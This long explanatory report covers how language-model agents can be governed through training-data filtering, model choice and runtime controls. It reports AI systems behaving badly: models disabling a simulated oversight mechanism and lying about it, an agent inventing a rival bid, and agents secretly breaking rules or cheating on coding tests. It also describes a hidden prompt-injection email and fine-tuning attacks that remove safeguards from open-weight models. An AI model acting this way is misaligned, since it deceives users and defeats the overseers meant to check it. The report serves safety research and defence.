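# Governing language-model agents through training data, model choice and runtime constraints

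## Language-model agents and the three points at which they can be governed

A language-model agent is a software system in which a language model decides, step by step, which tools to use to finish a task. The tools might be a web search, a company database, a mail account or a program that runs code. The model uses them by issuing structured requests known as tool calls, which are how it acts outside itself. People can govern an agent at three points: when a developer selects the model's training data, when someone picks a model for the job, and while the agent is working.

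A person can check a chatbot's false answer and discard it, but an agent with access to a bank account may already have acted on its mistake. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that splits a goal into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan, while people check on it much less often than it acts. Even so, 62% of respondents to a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies reported that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, as cited in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

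A procurement agent at a manufacturing firm, for example, searches for vendors, reads supplier emails, drafts purchase orders and sends mail. This routine work combines access to confidential prices, exposure to messages from strangers and the power to spend money.

### The agent loop

Suppose a maintenance manager asks the agent for 400 replacement bearings by the end of the month. Conventional software first combines the manager's request, the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each available tool into one long text, called the context. The software sends this to the backbone model, the language model that makes the agent's decisions, which returns either text or a tool call, such as a search for bearing suppliers. The software runs the search, adds the results to the context and sends the updated context back to the model, which may then propose an email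 asking for a quote. The cycle repeats until the order is sent or the agent reaches a limit on its number of steps.

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, write the loop down formally:

$$O_t = m(C_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = f_{\text{proc}}(O_t, C_t, t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the context at step $t$, $m$ is the model and $O_t$ is its output. The processing function $f_{\text{proc}}$ stands for the software that parses the output, runs any tool call and builds the next context. In this description, the model carries nothing over between calls and receives its whole context again each time. Any text in the context can therefore influence the next action, no matter who wrote it. To send an email, the model outputs a request that other software carries out, so a control can sit between the request and its effect.

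An agent's execution path is the ordered record of these steps, with the input and output of each. The path is not fixed in advance, and the same agent may take different paths on the same task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports observed paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

Part of the reason is that a language model normally draws each next word from a probability distribution. A developer can turn this sampling off, but some variation remains. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), commercial model services do not guarantee identical outputs for identical inputs even then, because providers process requests in batches and sometimes update a model without notice. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) adds three more causes: floating-point precision, differences in hardware, and tools that return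 different results on different days. No model setting can remove the last of these. If one supplier's website is down, for example, the agent writes to another supplier, and every later step builds on that reply.

Runs that look alike can also differ in important ways. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of an agent's tool calls, the arguments it passes to the tools and the final text the user reads. An agent could order 400 bearings in one run and 4,000 in another by calling the same tool at the same point in the sequence, with only the quantity argument changed.

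All this makes ordinary software testing less reliable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time with no change to the system. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that there is no single behaviour to verify before release, and that no one can fully govern an agent at design time. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments, but it seems right that decisions made before release cannot guarantee how an agent will behave. It is weaker against the claim that such decisions can make bad paths rarer, as training and model choice are meant to do.

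### From training data to a working agent

Several parties work on a model, using several kinds of data, before it orders any bearings. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text, removing duplicates and often some harmful material. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. This produces a base model with broad knowledge.

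The next stage is midtraining, a term developers use loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than the former and more than the latter, typically mixing general text with specialised material such as code, mathematics and worked instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists long-context ability among its uses, which is directly relevant to agents because their context tends to grow as results accumulate.

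Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of good responses, reward outputs that human raters prefer, and reward correct results on tasks that a program can check. Part of an agent's post-training can take place in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with a scoring rule, such as a mock purchasing system that awards a point for each correct order.

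The developer then releases the model. It may keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access through a programming interface, or publish them for anyone to download, run and retrain, which makes the model open-weight. A deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, chooses one of the released models. Someone connects that model to tools and grants it permissions, and the agent starts operating.

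The three decision points come at different stages of an agent's development and use. Data selection is a series of decisions, from the first web crawl to the last post-training task. Model choice comes between release and operation, and recurs whenever a better or cheaper model appears. Runtime constraints, the controls that allow, block, change or escalate an agent's actions, apply from the first live task onwards.

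Data selection changes the model $m$ itself. It can change the model's capabilities (what it can do) and its dispositions (what it tends to do). A model that was never trained on certain virology papers may be less able to help with dangerous biology, though experiments are needed to determine how much less. A model trained on many examples of honest negotiation may be less inclined to bluff. These changes affect every product that uses the model. Developers also select the data before anyone knows that the model will be used to buy bearings.

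Choosing a model means replacing one finished $m$ with another. The deployer cannot pick traits separately, so they must accept any vulnerability to planted instructions along with the model's good accuracy on invoices.

Runtime constraints leave $m$ unchanged and change $f_{\text{proc}}$, and therefore which proposed actions take effect. The model may keep proposing a forbidden payment, but no money moves. A system prompt instead changes the context, $C_t$, though people often call it a control. Kaptein and colleagues note that an instruction never to email customer data without approval makes the email statistically less likely, but doesn't stop it if the model proposes it anyway. Removing the agent's permission to send mail does prevent the email from being sent.

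The firm might worry, for example, that the agent will reveal one supplier's price to another. A developer could train the model on examples in which bids stay confidential. The firm could test several models and choose the one that leaks least. It could also use software to hold back any outgoing email that contains a figure from another supplier's quote. Only this filter would catch a leak the model had already written into an email, and it would miss one phrased as "you will need to come down by about a tenth".

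### Four hazards

The remedy for a bad action depends on where the action came from, and four origins are worth keeping apart.

Misuse occurs when the agent's own user wants to cause harm. For example, an employee might ask the procurement agent to identify the ingredients of a toxic substance and buy them in small lots from different vendors so that no vendor notices. The agent may do exactly what the user asked. Some misuse depends on rare knowledge that the model might lack, but much of it does not, such as having the agent draft orders to a shell company.

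In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider attacks an honest user's agent through material the agent reads. For example, a supplier's email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward all competing quotes to a given address. The attack works because language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only process, and this agent reads strangers' text every day. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which such attacks succeeded about one time in four against an agent running on GPT-4, which is now an old model. Bengio and colleagues find that the success rates developers report for prompt injection fell between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained relatively high when attackers had ten attempts.

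Harmful conduct can also originate in the model, without any malicious person involved. The procurement agent, instructed to get the lowest price, tells a supplier about a rival bid that does not exist. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which models, instructed to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Because the instruction was so strong, the experiments are better evidence of what the models could do than of how often they would do it in an office, but nobody had asked the models to disable oversight or lie about it.

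The most ordinary hazard is simple error, which requires no malicious person or hidden goal. Suppose the agent reads a price per pack of ten as a price per piece and orders 400 packs. In a chat window, the user would only see a wrong number. Here the number enters the agent's context, the agent uses it to book delivery and request payment, and the warehouse receives 4,000 bearings.

The four can be hard to tell apart from outside. A payment to the wrong account might result from a dishonest clerk, a doctored invoice, a model that took a shortcut to finish the task, or a misread digit, and the bank statement would look the same in each case. Even with the full record, the line between error and conduct that originates in the model is blurred. An invented rival bid, for example, could be a negotiating lie or a hallucination, the kind of confident false output to which language models are prone.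 A spending limit works whatever the cause, while retraining the model helps only if the model was the problem.

### Who holds each control

Developers hold the training data, deployers usually choose the model, and several firms split control at runtime. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the others relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine of the 30 explicitly let users choose among providers. HubSpot's agent builder supports only OpenAI's models and selects one automatically, so a business that builds its procurement agent there leaves the choice of model to HubSpot.

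Builder platforms tend to offer runtime safeguards as optional modules that the customer has to switch on. The model's provider may also run its own filters around each call, which the deployer does not control. Staufer and colleagues describe the agent as a joint product of platform and business user in which neither side fully sees the other's contribution, and the deployer cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour. The provider can also update the model without notice after the deployer has chosen it.

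Most deployers never see the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers and found that training data is among the subjects they disclose least about. The average score across all subjects fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of that drop, but scores also fell for most developers included in both years. Of the 39 models in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, only seven have full documentation of how the developer curated the data, and 51.3% have no information on measures against unsuitable training data. California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act do require some public disclosure (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025).

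Deployers that use an open-weight model, or a provider that sells fine-tuning, are a partial exception. They can add their own training data, such as a few thousand past purchase orders, after the developer has trained the model. This gives them some influence over the model's habits but doesn't reveal what went into pretraining.

No control at any of these points is dependable alone, so safety engineers combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare it with protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes but together cut the risk substantially. They illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. For an AI system, the layers might be a safety-trained model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and a monitor on the whole system. The procurement agent could have a model trained to resist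 planted instructions, a mail tool that writes only to approved suppliers, and a manager who signs off large orders. If each of two layers misses one bad order in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but as many as one in ten could if the layers share a blind spot.

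## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Some misuse of an agent depends on knowledge that few people have, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Data filtering is meant to keep such knowledge out of the backbone model by deleting the text that contains it before training. Much of the research concerns biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

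Many safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of text. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could protect better, since nobody can extract from a model what it never learned. But an agent can look up information its model lacks, and the value of filtering for agents depends largely on what happens when it does.

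### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. A training set holds hundreds of millions of documents, too many to examine closely, so the filter has a first stage that takes little compute and a more careful second one.

The first stage is a keyword blocklist. The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects. A program then searches every training document for these terms, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them in the training set. 91.58% of the pretraining documents pass this stage.

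The remaining documents, which can include many harmless ones such as a hospital's advice on washing hands, go to the second stage. This is a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 example documents. Experts had labelled the biology papers among them as either threat-related or general, and a language model had labelled the ordinary text. The classifier estimates the probability that each document contains unwanted content, and the filter deletes the document if that probability exceeds a set threshold.

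Deletion also reduces the amount of science in the training set, so in one version of the midtraining data, the researchers replaced the deleted documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. In pretraining, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

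The more important drawback is lost text. For pretraining, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which came to 8.42% of documents. They did the same to the midtraining data in their "strong" version and lost 9.36%. In the "weak" version, the classifier reviewed the flagged midtraining documents, and the loss fell to 4.96%. A developer who used both the blocklist and the classifier on all the data would probably keep a good part of the text that the blocklist alone removes.

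### Resistance to retraining

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). One model trained on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions.

They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. One question is about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.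 The researchers found no loss of performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

These questions measure proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are close to the dangerous ones but harmless in themselves. A model that answers them well may still be unable to guide anyone through growing a pathogen, which also takes laboratory technique, materials and extensive troubleshooting. O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may also depend on other abilities, such as tool use.

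The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents they had used to build the blocklist, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still had far less of the unwanted knowledge than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner, and in earlier studies, attacks had usually broken them within a few hundred steps.

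This attack was small in absolute terms, using about 0.06% as much text as the original training and taking 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands more. They expect the real obstacle to be finding good text to train on. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and truly hazardous material would presumably be harder to assemble. That seems reasonable for fine-tuning attacks, but an attacker who already has the right documents may not need to fine-tune at all.

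### When the agent looks the answer up

O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the same collection and had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question on each. An expert was meant to be able to answer from memory, while a layperson would find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The researchers then gave each model the questions both "closed-book", with nothing else, and "open-book", with the abstract in the context.

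The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well in the open-book form. Filtering had removed facts about viruses but not the ability to find an answer in a paragraph, which a model learns from all the other text.

The finding matters for agents because whatever an agent finds on the web goes into its context. That can include a paper the developer deleted from the training set. Most of the pretraining text in this experiment came from the web, so an agent with a browser might fetch pages that the filter removed.

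The result may not fully carry over to agents. The models in the experiment had no tools and no training in following instructions, and the researchers gave them the right abstract, which a real agent would have to find. A model trained without any text on a subject may fail to produce the right search terms, and a dangerous project would require findings from many papers, some of them contradictory. These differences should make filtering more useful against an agent than the open-book test suggests. However, today's backbone models are much better at reading comprehension than the 6.9-billion-parameter research model.

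Evidence from a model that does use tools supports the same conclusion. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. For biology, they rewarded the model for solving tasks with a web browser and for complying with unsafe requests. Its scores on many biology tests rose substantially, and they attribute most of the improvement to browsing and the loss of refusals. The model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

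#### Circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues did find that circuit breaking helped in the open-book test. Circuit breaking is a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It works on activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The developer trains small add-on components at several layers to keep the activations unchanged on harmless examples and make them orthogonal (at right angles) to the originals on harmful ones, so that later layers cannot use them.

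The scrambling responds to the text the model is processing, including text that a search tool has just supplied. Filtered models with circuit breaking had trouble answering the biology questions correctly even when the abstract was in their context.

Fine-tuning can easily undo circuit breaking, though. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, those with circuit breaking alone quickly regained their knowledge of biology, while the filtered models still lacked it. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its old purchase orders might therefore unknowingly disable the safeguard. Circuit breaking would probably also hinder honest users. If it prevents an attacker's agent from making sense of an abstract, it would presumably do the same to a vaccine researcher's agent.

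Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, because filtering holds up under fine-tuning and circuit breaking holds up when someone supplies the text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues combined the two attacks by fine-tuning the models on biology papers and giving them the abstract in the prompt. This defeated every defence they tested, including filtering and circuit breaking together. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, but if a company keeps the parameters on its own servers, outsiders can do it only if the company offers fine-tuning.

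#### Does it matter if people can search anyway?

O'Brien and colleagues partly defend filtering by arguing that if a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing for a single fact on a single page, but less so for an agent that can run hundreds of searches, explain the jargon and fit the results into a plan. Much of the help such an agent gives comes from reading what it finds, and filtering doesn't remove that ability.

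They also argue that the weakness can be an advantage when a provider runs the model itself. The provider could store dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model search it only when working for a trusted user. A vaccine laboratory would then get full answers, while the same model would lack that knowledge when serving the public.

This replaces a decision about training data with a tool permission that the provider can grant or withdraw for each customer. It works only while the provider controls what enters the agent's context. A customer who connects the agent to the open web or uploads a folder of papers bypasses the database. With an open-weight model, no one controls access to the database.

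Filtering can make other controls more effective. A model that never learned something in training can't recall it and has to receive it through the context, where software can inspect it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) predict that an advanced model would also have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which would give classifiers on live traffic much more to detect than a short answer from memory. Although this is only a prediction, it is a good reason to filter the training data of a model that will have a search tool.

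### Filtering words instead of whole documents

A document filter keeps or deletes whole pages. One page in Rathi and Radford's data praises hydroponic farming and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A filter for medical text must either delete the farming content or keep the mentions of bacteria. Rathi and Radford instead marked individual tokens and tried two ways of handling them. In loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In removal, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaces them in the input.

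To get enough labels, the researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words. They picked out about 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The neighbours of a marked token needed only one weaker match, so that whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" would be marked. The researchers then trained a small classifier, which needed little compute, to imitate these labels on the full training set.

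Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These were too small to show truly dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medicine and keep biology. They measured success as a slowdown in training:

$$S = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, and $L$ is its loss on medical text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. $C_0(L)$ is the computation needed to reach the same loss by training on unfiltered text. If $S = C/C_0(L)$ is 7,000, the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

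The table gives Rathi and Radford's results for their largest models. Unlearning, the comparison in the second row, means fine-tuning a finished model to make it forget a subject.

| Measure | Document filtering | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown on medical text | about 30 times | over 7,000 times |
| Medical text needed to undo the safeguard, compared with unlearning | 1.5 times as much | 13 times as much |
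| After training to refuse medical questions only | refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones | refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise on ordinary ones |

Token filtering also did less damage to neighbouring subjects. The researchers varied the strictness of both filters on models with 521 million parameters, deleting between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, the token filter preserved more ability in biology. In the largest models, it still slightly reduced ability in biology but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

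The gap between 30 and 7,000 probably overstates the practical difference. On two sets of medical exam questions, both kinds of filtering reduced the models' scores to around chance. The difference was clearer when the models wrote their own answers, because token filtering harmed medical responses far more.

Document filtering was more than ten times as durable as the alternatives in Deep Ignorance, but only one and a half times as durable in the study in the table's second row. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes, alternative methods and measures of recovery, so their results don't contradict each other, but they leave the advantage of document filtering uncertain.

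How well filtering will work on larger models is also uncertain. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging, but larger models also needed less medical text to recover, relative to their pretraining compute. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few that a search tool supplies.

Other researchers have combined filtering with further changes to training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore a one-billion-parameter model's performance as after filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues taught their filtered models false biology during midtraining, but this often raised the models' scores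 on the biothreat questions, perhaps because the models still learned something from the fake papers about how such questions work. A model that takes more retraining to restore may still be able to use a paper supplied in its context.

### The gpt-oss result and the problem of cyber knowledge

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is the main evidence that filtering can have little effect. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful text, especially on hazardous biology, and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and did the same with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. In the comparison, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, though an effective cut should have lowered its scores.

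*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites the gpt-oss result as a case where an implementation of filtering proved ineffective. The result doesn't fully support that claim, because Wallace and colleagues did not compare gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. They mainly tested the effect of halving some datasets, and a model can still learn most of what a dataset teaches from half of it. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in a classifier's errors made filtering considerably less effective. The gpt-oss result is therefore good evidence against removing only part of the material on a subject, but it doesn't show much about the effect of removing all of it.

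OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model stayed below the company's "High" risk level in biology even after adversarial fine-tuning. Because that result reflects everything about the model, it doesn't show how much the training-data filters contributed.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering seems to work when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It has not worked well for very narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as toxic language, which depend on data that changes a model's dispositions. They leave open whether it can work where harmful and useful abilities are closely linked, as with hacking and cyber defence.

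That case is difficult because attackers and defenders need the same information. Suppose the procurement firm's software has a flaw that lets outsiders read its supplier database. An attacker could use a description of the flaw to get in, and the firm's programmer could use it to repair the software. A token filter cannot separate these uses because they rely on the same sentence. *Deep Ignorance* dealt with knowledge that is easier to separate, since a model can be useful for nearly everything without knowing much about enhancing viruses, whereas an agent that writes or maintains software has to know how software fails.

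Hacking also depends on skills that no filter for cyber text would remove. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges, it hardly improved, and web browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with security and came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. These observations date from August 2025 and describe one model, but developers try to build the skills it lacked into every agent, and removing them would make an agent worse at ordinary tasks such as ordering bearings.

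*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither keyword rules nor coarse edits to a model can separate them. It proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training data and putting a marker before each one, so that the model keeps the knowledge and learns when to refuse. The model would remain useful to a security team, but this approach gives up the main advantage of filtering, which is that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge even if an attacker removes its refusals.

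### What developers disclose about their filters

A deployer that wants a model trained on filtered data will have trouble finding out which models qualify. Rathi and Radford say that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. But O'Brien and colleagues looked at such statements in 2025 and found none that gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, how it had done so, or how it had checked the result.

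Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is more specific than most about data filtering. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, built for coding and agentic work. Reflection AI removed duplicate text, sexual content and unnecessary or sensitive personal data from the training set. It plans to add filters for individual harms in future training, which implies that Beam had no dedicated filter for biological weapons or hacking.

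Beam answered 52% of the text questions correctly in a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts, and tied for third among 13 open-weight models. The score shows how much virology knowledge a deployer can now download, though not how filtering the training data would have changed it. Reflection AI rates the biological risk as "Limited" because it compares Beam with similar open-weight models already available. By that standard, one developer's decision not to filter makes it easier for the next to do the same.

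Anthropic's public descriptions are more general. The company says on its Transparency Hub that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, including removing duplicates. For Claude Opus 5, it also issued a *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a standardised document that accompanies the model's release in the European Union. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the model's system card, the blogger thezvi writes that Opus 5 is weaker at offensive hacking and dangerous biology partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. That could equally mean filtering the pretraining text or leaving hacking exercises out of post-training. A deployer would need to know which, because the experiments on whether a model's ignorance lasts concern pretraining text.

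Developers of specialised biology models have been more exact about what they leave out. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open without a large set of viral proteins. Until that study, nobody had tested how well these exclusions withstand fine-tuning. This matters for agents too, because an agent whose own model knows little virology could call one of these biology models as a tool.

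## Selecting training data to shape how a model behaves

A procurement agent needs a tendency to bluff, but no rare knowledge, to invent a rival bid and get a lower price, so deleting specialized texts such as virology papers from its training data won't stop it. Casper and colleagues concluded that filtering has not worked well on general tendencies. Much of the research on these tendencies concerns text and tasks that developers add to the training data.

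### Adding stories about AI systems

Training sets contain a lot of writing about AI, from novels in which a computer turns on its crew to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AI described in their training data. If they do, training on text about misaligned AI (AI that acts against the intentions of its developers or users) could contribute to misalignment.

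The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on about 50 billion more. One model trained on unfiltered text. For another, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other text. The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which language models wrote as news articles, lecture transcripts, film plots and similar texts. In each document, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, and the text explains why it rejected the alternative. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

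The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. For the 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind, good and bad, per question. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, so these held-out questions are the fairer test.

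The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped on both sets of questions, while the bad examples made no difference on the held-out set. But the same model wrote all the questions in the same format, and the synthetic documents covered many of the same themes, so only the particular situations were held out.

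All four models went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When a system prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model trained on aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on misaligned examples was also better aligned than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to target in post-training.

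Adding the aligned documents only in midtraining, the last 9% of the base model's training, gave most of the benefit of adding them throughout, so developers may not need to train a model from scratch. Among the post-trained models, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the documents were added throughout and 15.2% when they were added in a short extra stage after midtraining. The models with aligned examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

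These are single-turn questions with two options, so the models never called a tool or worked through a long task, and at this size they couldn't have done so competently. A model that picks the honest option here might still invent a rival bid twenty steps into a negotiation. The researchers also trained only one model per condition because of the cost.

### Why adding good examples beat removing bad ones

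A model that has read almost nothing about AI in dangerous situations has learned neither good nor bad behaviour in them. The aligned documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and then decides against it. Tice and colleagues think this is why adding these documents worked better than filtering, and the explanation is plausible. But the comparison favours the added documents, because the researchers wrote them around the same kind of choice that the test presents. The gap between 22% and 6% on the held-out questions suggests that this similarity doesn't fully explain their advantage.

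Another weakness of filtering is that a model can infer harmful information from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They counted a sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, since a patient might ask about side effects, but the reverse as harmful, because telling someone which drug causes heart failure could help a poisoner. They then pretrained small models of about 135 million parameters on different versions of this world's text.

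Deleting the harmful sentences from the training data did not stop the model from complying with harmful requests. It complied with 30.6% of them when attackers supplied the opening words of the answer, and with 43.2% after further training on harmless data. The model had learned the connection in one direction and could reverse it. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings led to higher rates, 43% and 62%. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

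Li and colleagues instead kept the text that filtering would remove. They used a small classifier to label each passage of up to about 100 words "safe" or "unsafe", and inserted the label directly after the passage. A model trained on this text learns to label its own output and to stop after an "unsafe" label. In the artificial world, this cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% while accuracy stayed at 75%. The method also made attacks less successful against a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of real web text.

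The results of both studies support training a model on bad conduct, or its ingredients, together with a judgement on it. Li and colleagues wanted models to refuse malicious users, whereas Tice and colleagues wanted models to behave well when nobody had asked for anything harmful. Neither study used agents. With an agent, each judgement would come after the text it assesses, so the software would have to wait for the judgement before running a tool call.

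### Whether the effect reaches agents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, which can use tools. The researchers used the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining* to train one copy of the model on 340 million tokens of aligned examples and another on the same number of tokens of misaligned examples. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and related questions, with no safety training.

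On the two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. The agent tests gave each copy chances to break rules secretly or to cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The three copies did not differ significantly on average across these tests, and on some of them the copy trained on misaligned examples behaved best. The closest available test of the original idea on agents therefore showed no benefit, though OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and a larger or different set of documents might do better.

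A related approach replaces stories with explanations of the model's rules. In what Anthropic calls model spec midtraining, developers first train the model on synthetic documents that discuss what its rules are and why it has them, then on demonstrations of following them. The explanations are meant to guide the model where the demonstrations are ambiguous.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this hope with a task similar to purchasing. A model receives details of a trade route and five ships, and has to choose a ship. It can pick the cheapest or follow a charter, a list of seven rules that sometimes requires a more expensive one. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter required the cheapest ship. The examples were therefore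 consistent with either following the charter or minimising cost.

When the two motives later pointed to different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest ship over the charter, and the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions still endorsed the charter about equally often.

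Midtraining also helped only modestly with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Even when every example favoured the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed such rules 53% of the time, up from 19% without the charter documents. Another model, trained with reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest ship.

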